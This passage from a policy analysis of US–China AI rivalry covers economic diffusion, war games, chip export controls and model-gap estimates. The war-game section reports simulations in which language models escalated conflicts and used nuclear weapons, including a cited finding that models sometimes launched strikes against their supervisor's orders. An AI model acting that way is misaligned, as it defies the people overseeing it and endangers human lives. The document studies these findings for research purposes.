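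To illustrate the theory, suppose one country's AI makes the workers who use it 30 per cent more productive, but only a tenth of its economy uses it. Its rival's AI makes workers 20 per cent more productive, but half of the economy uses it. Productivity across the whole economy rises by 3 per cent in the first country and 10 per cent in the rival. To catch up without spreading its AI any further, the first country would need a model that doubled the productivity of the workers using it.

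A government that believed Ding would put less effort into getting the best model first. It would pay for technical training below the level of elite researchers, help ordinary companies and public agencies adopt AI, and support common standards so that systems work together. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argued that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. If he is right, Washington may be most anxious about getting the best model first, which it needs less than its existing advantage in spreading technology.

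His theory is about economic power over decades, so it is less useful for explaining war, where dominating a single industry can matter enormously if the war starts at the right time. Germany's strength in chemicals did not make it the leading economy, but it let German factories make explosives from nitrogen in the air after the British blockade cut off imported nitrates in 1914. Without that, Germany might have had to stop fighting much sooner.

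The more serious reply is that AI may be unlike electricity or the computer, because it can do research. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but American factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after engineers worked out how to redesign buildings around them. AI systems could do much of the equivalent redesign themselves, and would reach many users through computers they already own. If they also automated AI research, a country a few months ahead might soon have the model that doubles productivity in the example, and much more. Inventing early would then matter a great deal, and might lead to wide adoption.

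Past cases cannot rule this out, because no earlier technology improved itself. But faster research does not remove all the delays Ding describes, such as the time it takes to change the law or persuade hospital managers to trust the result. His theory will therefore probably fit shipbuilding or medicine better than software and cyberattacks, where there is less to build and a short lead is most likely to be decisive.

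*National Power After AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raises a different doubt about treating AI as a race. It argues that major innovations change which assets are valuable, as railways did by favouring countries rich in the raw materials for steel. A state could win the race by today's measures and find that AI had made other assets more important. The paper does not claim to know which assets those would be, so its argument is hard to act on, but it does give states a reason not to base a whole strategy on one measure of who is ahead.

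### How armies use what they have

CSET also mentions Blitzkrieg, in which the German army combined motor vehicles and radios in a new way. France fell in six weeks, even though France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany in May 1940 and many of theirs had thicker armour.

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that since about 1917 the outcome of land battles has depended heavily on whether armies use what he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while other troops fire at the enemy to stop them from shooting back. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth, and keep reserves. These methods are hard to learn, and some governments do not trust their junior officers enough to allow them.

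He chose battles that theories based on technology or numbers should have explained well. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines with hardly any tanks, when most people thought the machine gun had made this impossible. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, three British armoured divisions attacked after an enormous air bombardment. They met a deep, well-prepared German defence, lost several hundred tanks and advanced about seven miles.

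The American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000 in the Gulf War. Biddle argues that technology made the victory so one-sided only because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as digging conspicuous positions and failing to post sentries. American marines in tanks designed around 1960 also suffered very few losses. On his reading, better weapons mainly increase an unskilled enemy's losses.

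Drones in Ukraine are a harder test of Biddle's theory. By 2025 Ukrainian commanders attributed most Russian losses to drones, and both armies have found it very difficult to move troops in the open. Biddle could answer that this makes cover and dispersion more important, and that neither side's drones have produced a quick victory. His critics could reply that cover protects soldiers less now that a cheap machine can find and follow one of them. It is probably too early to tell who is right. AI that both flew drones and planned battles might replace some of the human skill on which his theory depends.

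If Biddle is right, deterrence also depends on an attacker's guess about how well the defender would use its technology. A Chinese general can count American drones more easily than he can judge whether their crews and commanders would use them well. If he underestimates those crews and commanders, as many people underestimated Ukraine's army in 2022, the better technology will not deter him.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

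Proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project", and the name MAIM, invite comparison with nuclear weapons, and the two technologies do have similarities. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and difficult to make, and training the largest models requires big, conspicuous sites. Scientists in both fields have warned that their work could end in catastrophe.

But the bomb had one use, and everyone saw what it did in August 1945. Governments owned it and sold it to nobody, while companies develop most advanced AI and sell it to customers around the world. The same model may write advertisements and look for software flaws. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, whereas Stalin had to build reactors and factories even after his spies had obtained much of the American design.

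The comparison also gives little support to the idea that staying ahead keeps the peace. Once the Soviet Union could be sure of destroying several American cities in return, a larger American arsenal added much less to deterrence. With nuclear weapons, there is a rough point at which a country has enough, and much of the stability of the later Cold War came from both sides having reached it. It is not clear that AI has such a point. A country with the second-best AI may be able to defend itself, or the best AI may defeat its own every time, and nuclear history does not show which is true.

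Counting is also much harder with AI than with missiles. Satellite photographs did a great deal to end the belief in a missile gap, because a launch site is large and fixed and has one obvious purpose. A photograph of a data centre is much less conclusive, which is the problem Arnold raised about MAIM.

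## What war games and simulated crises have found

In a war game, researchers can run the same invented crisis many times and change one thing, such as who makes the decisions or what the players know about their rival. Historians cannot replay July 1914 with a smaller British fleet to see whether Germany would have behaved differently. But players in a war game risk nothing, so they may be bolder than real leaders.

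Games about AI and escalation deal with two separate dangers. Software might make a crisis worse when armed forces let it pick targets, advise commanders or act by itself. Or human leaders might take more risks because they think a rival is ahead in AI. Either danger can arise without the other. For example, a government could keep AI out of its command posts and still panic about a rival's data centres. Most experiments put software in the decision loop, so they provide little evidence on whether treating AI as a race makes human leaders more aggressive, as critics of the race framing fear.

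### People commanding autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes a war game with autonomous forces. The players faced a conventional crisis and could choose how much freedom to give their machines. They used this choice to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended.

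This resembles Schelling's idea that a state can frighten an opponent by letting a crisis slip partly out of its control. But the opponent has to know about the loss of control, and nobody can see a software setting from outside. A state that secretly let its drones fire without human approval would risk an accidental war without deterring anyone.

The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One plausible reason is that an attacker who sinks a crewed ship kills sailors and can expect a stronger response from their government than for destroying a drone. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that machine speed can cause escalation but not how often.

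A later game was closer to a proper experiment. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams of advisers to an American president. In the scenario, set in 2026, a US carrier group meets a large number of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the advisers must recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well its crew was trained. In the second half, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. China then either escalates or tries to keep things as they are.

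Only China's behaviour had a detectable effect on what the experts chose; the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This is weak evidence against the idea that better military AI changes how leaders behave in a crisis. There were only about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They also varied the quality of the Americans' own weapon rather than which country led in AI.

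### Early language models as national leaders

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to three of OpenAI's large language models. Each model simulated teams of experts in 80 games for each version of the instructions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on 10 and 9. However, GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels.

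The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told the models that they should. Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. The models could imitate an average group of experts fairly well but could not show how people with particular beliefs would behave.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation with no human players. In each run, one language model controlled all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. They scored each action from −2 for a step towards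 peace to 60 for a nuclear strike.

All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 after a neutral start. These scores can seem worse than they are because they include posturing and non-violent hostility. GPT-4 took no violent actions after a neutral start but still averaged almost 10.

GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent or less of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. An unfinished version of GPT-4, without the usual safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, and in one case the stated reason was "We have it! Let's use it."

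All the models also built up their countries' armed forces in every starting situation, even though they could have gained political stability by disarming. This resembles the security dilemma, but it may also reflect the conflicting aims that Rivera and colleagues gave some of the countries, including overturning the existing order. They did not have people play the same game, so nobody knows whether human players would have armed less. They called their results a proof of concept and warned that different instructions might have made the models more or less aggressive.

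In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested that possibility by repeating the neutral scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral, running each version ten times. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.4 to 2.8, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation made little difference, which suggests that telling a model what to think about works better than giving it background reading.

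Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to call for restrictions on language models in national security work. But if an instruction of fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, as they found, a careless or hostile instruction of the same length might double it. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave way to every threat would have scored very well. The experiment therefore could not show whether a model would avoid needless wars without surrendering, which is what a government wants from an adviser.

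### What later models did

These early models are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. The study found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and that models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

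The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games across seven kinds of crisis. On every turn, both players announced an intended action, then secretly chose their actual one from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

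In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

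GPT-5.2's two all-out attacks were accidents. Payne had programmed a small chance that an action would be more extreme than the player had chosen, and only that player would be told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a very severe option both times, but not the most severe one.

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the opposing model back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them, and no model made even a minor concession in 329 turns. A larger nuclear arsenal did not help when the opponent expected restraint. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger arsenal but lost every time to the other two models, which had learned to predict that it would hold back. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight, but in only 17 per cent of its games without a deadline.

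The rules probably account for much of this aggression. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The players saw descriptions of their options but not the underlying scores, though they could see how earlier turns had gone. A player could win with an all-out nuclear attack unless the other side launched one on the same turn. Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, but a game in which a player can win a nuclear war leaves out most of what real leaders fear.

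Still, the rules did not force escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing ground.

Payne also tested what happens when one power is rising and another declining. In every such game the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, which is the logic of preventive attack. But the scenario given to the rising power included the words "this opportunity may not come again", so the models may have been following a strong hint. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He also cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the crises in which they appeared.

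Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a larger and simpler test. They asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 invented situations, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, but recommended nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

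GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 per cent of such games. GPT-5.2 used one in 64 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the deadlines, the rewards for escalating, and an opponent that kept hitting back.

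The models in Jensen's study were also inconsistent. The five answers to each crisis question all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something milder at least once.

The country a model was advising affected its choices more than the wording of the prompt did. On average the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some prompts included extra sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences increased the figure by about 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and China's GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. So the strong effect of instructions that Elbaum and Panter found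 in one small model may not carry over to larger ones, although they tested a different kind of instruction, which asked the model to consider de-escalation.

Jensen and colleagues do not treat the differences between countries as bias, since some governments do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. They had no human answers for comparison, and a single multiple-choice question leaves out bargaining, consulting allies and asking for more information. They advise testing the exact system an organisation plans to use, because its instructions, documents and tools could change the results. That seems sensible, given how much the two studies of GPT-5.2 differ.

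### Officials facing a rival's AI

None of these experiments shows how a human president would react to news that China was about to build AGI. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come closer. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions by October 2025, covering nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so sessions averaged about 13 players.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario directly about rivalry over AI. The players act as the president's most senior national security advisers. They learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company has crossed a threshold it claims is AGI and wants the government's help. RAND ran this scenario six times.

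The players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected it to give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. They were also more open to steps that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China, including some that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI itself than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

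This is the best evidence so far that beliefs about an AI race affect how willing people are to take risks, and it fits the theoretical work on preventive attack. But all six groups faced a Chinese project, so there is no comparison group without one. The researchers also did not control who believed in a first-mover advantage. People who already favoured a hard line on China may have been quicker to accept that AGI would be decisive, in which case their hawkishness would have led to the belief rather than resulted from it.

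Predd and colleagues also found that the players wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly, which would help it avoid acting on a false alarm.

Other exercises treat AI mainly as a source of accidents and attacks. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario about an AI-driven cyberattack, in which the players stressed the need to prepare defences beforehand. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Such exercises can help governments prepare for a crisis, but they do not test whether being behind in AI makes a government more aggressive.

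In the game Intelligence Rising, teams represent governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that government teams that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the front-runner from deploying a transformative system, and that the game's developers were growing more worried about this.

The conclusions rest on facilitators' memories of 43 games, not on a controlled comparison. The developers designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and it starts from something close to a race. The games therefore show that intelligent people can persuade themselves to attack a rival's AI project, but not that an AI race makes them more likely to attack than any other contest would.

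In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two US House committees played Washington in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The exercise may be good practice for cyber defence, but drawing conclusions about China's intentions from it would be risky, because an agent built from published doctrine and known operations cannot show what Chinese leaders would do in a situation they have never faced.

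### A game that would test the claim

A better test would give human teams the same crisis and change only what they believed about AI. Each team could play a government considering a blockade or an attack over disputed territory. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the teams that their rival was 18 months ahead in AI, and the other half that the two countries were level. The numbers of ships, missiles and troops would be the same for every team. The information about AI would be one paragraph in a longer briefing, so that the players did not guess what the researchers were testing.

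Teams that think their rival is ahead in AI should use force less often than teams that think they are level if a lead deters, and more often if it provokes preventive attacks. Researchers could also tell some of the teams facing a stronger rival that the gap was growing and others that it was stable. Theory suggests the growing gap would be more dangerous.

Another group of teams could read that the rival was ahead in missiles instead of AI. If they behaved like the teams facing an AI lead, the effect would not be specific to AI, and the government might achieve it by buying missiles.

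In Tantalus, a game described in War on the Rocks, players choose an action before they receive any deterrent threats from other players. If researchers recorded what each team planned before a threat and what it did afterwards, they could count the attacks that the threat had prevented, which historians can rarely do.

The experiment would have to be large. If 20 per cent of the level teams used force, compared with 40 per cent of the teams that thought they were behind, the researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The two groups together would have more than three times as many teams as Lamparth and colleagues had, and roughly 700 people if the teams were the same size. Adding the growing gap or the missile lead would require still more.

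Language models would be much cheaper than human players, but they are poor substitutes in this test, which depends on how people react to a belief about their rival. The models in Lamparth's study behaved much the same whether they were simulating pacifists or sociopaths. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to check them against people first. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses language models to study theories of conflict, does not assume that they behave as human leaders do. Researchers could still use models to find confusing instructions before recruiting officials.

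The hardest part would be finding the right players. The White House claims that American pre-eminence deters other governments, above all China's, so the most useful players would be Chinese officials and officers who believed that the United States was ahead. Beijing is unlikely to let them take part in a game at an American university. Researchers could recruit retired officials or Chinese academics instead. A game played only by Americans would mainly show how Washington might behave if it fell behind.

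## What chip export controls have done

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep China behind in AI by limiting the chips it can buy and make. These controls are the main real-world test of competition through the technology stack. Their effects are hard to isolate, because Washington has changed the rules almost every year and nobody can observe how China would have done with continued access to American chips.

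The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the controls' stated aims since 2018 as limiting China's ability to obtain or make advanced chips, and curbing its use of them for AI. Both aims are closer to defence than to deterrence, so the controls' record is better evidence of whether Washington can keep a lead, and what it gives up to do so, than of whether the lead deters anyone.

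### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What Washington did | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the best AI chips and the equipment for making them | Nvidia's A800 and H800, altered to meet the rules |
| October 2023 | Tightened the performance limits, which caught the A800 and H800 | Nvidia's weaker H20, and better chips rented abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricted more chipmaking equipment and many more Chinese companies | The same |
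| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips | The same, because the next administration never enforced the rule |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20 | Better chips rented abroad |
| July 2025 | Reversed its decision on the H20 | The H20 again, and chips rented abroad |
| January 2026 | Began considering licences for the stronger H200 | The H200 with approval, and chips rented abroad |
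| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies | The H200 with approval, and smaller amounts of rented compute |

Each version of the controls left a gap, and Nvidia usually designed a chip to fit it. The A800 and H800 could calculate about as fast as the originals but passed data between chips more slowly. The H20 was much slower at calculation but had high memory bandwidth, so it was better at running finished models than at training new ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that supporters of the controls came to see the H20 as the last hardware chokepoint. Reasoning models and AI agents do much of their computing after training, and the H20 was good at that work.

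The Hudson Institute (2026), a conservative think tank that wants stricter controls, criticises the administration for blocking sales of the H20 chip to China and then reversing the decision three months later. The administration later allowed H200 sales as well, with a 25 per cent tariff. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes mixed signals in January 2026, when officials reopened H200 sales while Congress was trying to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

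Renting chips remotely was legal because the Commerce Department did not treat cloud computing as an export. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to about 2,300 advanced chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring such services under export controls, according to Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring.

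The Commerce Department's November rule restricts some remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone there might pass them on, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

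"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a performance measure on which an Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. INF Tech would have had at least three times the limit. Operators have to count linked data centres together, but a Chinese developer could presumably still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected ones. Training a large model that way would be awkward, but running one would work well.

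The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, said the rule covers "super intelligence" chips, meaning AI chips in general (BIS, 2026). Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to measure any effect. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. But the administration is still interested in controlling models. In 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum.

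### How much compute China has

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, and China 4.6 million. Almost 60 per cent of the Chinese total were chips that American companies had weakened for the Chinese market, and Huawei supplied the rest. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, writes in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. The American lead is therefore seven to one in compute but three to one in chips, probably largely because the average American chip is faster, although the two estimates also have different sources.

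Huawei's output is the least certain of these figures. CSIS put it at 1.9 million chips over 2024 and 2025. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Part of the gap may be chips that Huawei assembled from parts made in Taiwan, obtained through an intermediary before TSMC cut off the supply. If Kessler was right, China's own factories were adding very little. But he was defending his department's policy, and CSIS expects China to keep its true production secret.

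Smuggling is even harder to count, and CSIS left it out. CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median is about 3 per cent of the Chinese total by number of chips, but a larger share by computing power, because weak chips aren't worth the risk of smuggling. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief argues that controls are still effective at this level of smuggling because they make the same chips much more expensive for Chinese developers.

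CSIS doubts that national totals matter most, because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place to keep up in training. The largest American training clusters in 2025 had about 100,000 chips, roughly 2 per cent of China's stock, so the Chinese government could have matched them by directing chips to one company. A leading model that requires a million chips would take up over a fifth of that stock, and one that requires several million would force China to build or buy many more. On this argument, the controls were never likely to stop a Chinese laboratory from keeping up in 2025, but they are supposed to make the race too expensive by about 2030.

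Compute also determines how much a country can use a model it already has, which comparisons of model quality don't measure. Even if Chinese developers built a model that was as good as the best American one and needed the same computing power, American companies, with seven times the compute, could run seven times as many copies of theirs. They could use those copies to do research, write software or search for weaknesses in foreign networks.

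### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones run from almost nothing to about nine months. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14.

The most careful government measurement comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months. CAISI chose its nine tests before seeing any results, and two of them were hidden, so developers could not easily have trained for them. DeepSeek's model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest and came close on a set of science questions (90 per cent against 96). It scored 44 per cent against 78 on rewriting programs in another language, which was one of the hidden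 tests, and 32 per cent against 71 on finding security flaws.

CAISI used a statistical method that psychologists apply to exams to combine the scores, taking into account the difficulty of each task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

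In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one ranking, for coding the parts of a website that users see. But cyber capabilities matter more for deterrence, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the best models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

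Percentages make the gap between US and Chinese models look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index puts it at 2.7 per cent (Caixin Global, 2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 per cent in October. On Epoch AI's scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158, also a 3 per cent difference. But Epoch AI considers 8 points similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 5 points is more than half a generation.

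A gap measured in months is easier to understand, but it also depends on the method. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model in September that scores 150, and the best American model scored 148 in January and 154 in May. The gap is eight months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and four months from the May model, which still scores higher. A line drawn between the two American scores passes 150 in mid-February, which makes the gap almost seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers smooth lines like this because companies release models at irregular intervals.

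All these comparisons use released models. American laboratories also have stronger, unreleased models, and Chinese laboratories may too, so the gap that would matter in a crisis could be quite different from the measured one.

### What would have happened without controls

The gap alone does not show whether the controls worked. If it is eight months today and would have been three without controls, the controls have gained the United States five months. If Chinese companies would have been eight months behind anyway, because they started later or had less money, the controls have gained nothing. A shortage of chips may even have forced Chinese engineers to find efficient methods they would otherwise have neglected, in which case the controls have narrowed the gap.

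Changes over time do not settle the question either. A chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, shows China roughly 26 points behind the US in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. Critics of the controls cite the fall to 3 points, which followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, but supporters could equally cite the later rise to 9.

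R1 is a poor test of the controls because it was built on DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Chips stay in use for years, so a ban affects models trained several years later more than those trained the same year. The later rise might mean the 2023 rules were starting to work, but American companies were also spending far more on AI by then.

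Chinese companies' own statements are better evidence. According to the Hudson Institute, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. They may be exaggerating to excuse weak products or win subsidies, but several competitors probably wouldn't complain about a shortage if they had enough chips.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under the latest restrictions. That would be only one month more than CAISI measured in April, a difference well within the error of either estimate. The November rule could provide a better test. If Chinese laboratories that relied on renting chips abroad slow down in 2027 and those that used chips at home do not, that contrast will be stronger evidence of the controls' effect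 than the national gap.

### Copying from American models

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets Chinese developers make up for some of the missing chips, because an American model does the compute-heavy work of producing good answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an article carried by AsiaOne. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. Such work has since moved from universities into ordinary industrial use.

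Anthropic's accusations, which SCSP has compiled, are on a much larger scale. Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributes 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks in spring 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody outside the company has checked these counts, and Anthropic has long argued for stricter controls on China.

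An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The second view fits the record somewhat better, because DeepSeek was responsible for the sharpest narrowing, in January 2025, but for by far the smallest share of the exchanges Anthropic counted. However, DeepSeek could have copied from other American companies, and SCSP itself warns that test scores do not show whether progress was home-grown or copied.

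A rival six months behind is much less threatening if it got there mostly by copying than if it got there alone. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), an essay about whether the United States could safely slow down, divides Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, people and data and those that come from the United States. A developer that depends on copying will tend to follow closely without overtaking, and will slow down when the leader does. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that too much distillation would leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

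It would also mean that selling access to a model gives away part of the lead. American companies can block accounts or keep their best models for themselves, but they earn their money by selling what the models produce. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials correctly told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitment.

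### Whether the lead is worth the price

The best argument for the controls is that they limit the scale of China's AI development even though they leak. CSIS compares China's efforts to piece together smuggled, weakened and domestic chips to a game of Tetris. In its view, this approach can fill one large data centre but will fall short when leading companies need millions of the newest chips every few years. The United States also has an advantage in running models, so the controls could be worth keeping even if Chinese models were nearly as good as American ones.

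Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip export controls put too much faith in hardware. Better algorithms and model designs account for a growing share of AI progress, smugglers move chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and Washington changes its rules so often that allies cannot plan around them. DeepSeek produced a competitive model at a much lower price despite the controls.

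The point about inconsistency is hard to dispute, but the one about algorithms is weaker than it looks. If both countries adopt a method that makes every chip three times as productive, a country with seven times the compute keeps its sevenfold advantage. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies could use them too. Efficiency closes the gap only if one side keeps its methods secret or if extra computing power stops being useful. Chatham House also recommends limits on compute, checks on who uses cloud services and controls on how people use models, so it is asking for wider controls rather than none.

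American companies bear part of the cost of export controls. The Asia Society cites a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in April 2024, which compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under the controls with other companies. The affected suppliers' combined market value fell by about $130 billion, as did their profits, borrowing and employment. They also stopped selling to some Chinese customers that the rules did not cover, and the study found no sign that they had replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

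This is the best measurement of the costs, but it mostly covers the period before the AI boom. Nvidia has since gained far more in market value than all those suppliers lost. Share-price falls also reflect investors' forecasts, which may have been wrong. The Asia Society's own prediction that controls will cripple American makers of chipmaking equipment goes further than the study supports. In 2023 and 2024 Chinese buyers rushed to stockpile equipment, which temporarily raised these companies' sales to China.

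Triolo also believes the controls have done political harm by blocking progress on international AI safety, because no set of rules will work without China. The agreements of 2026 are partial evidence against this, since Trump and Xi set up their AI dialogue with controls in place, although they have agreed on very little so far.

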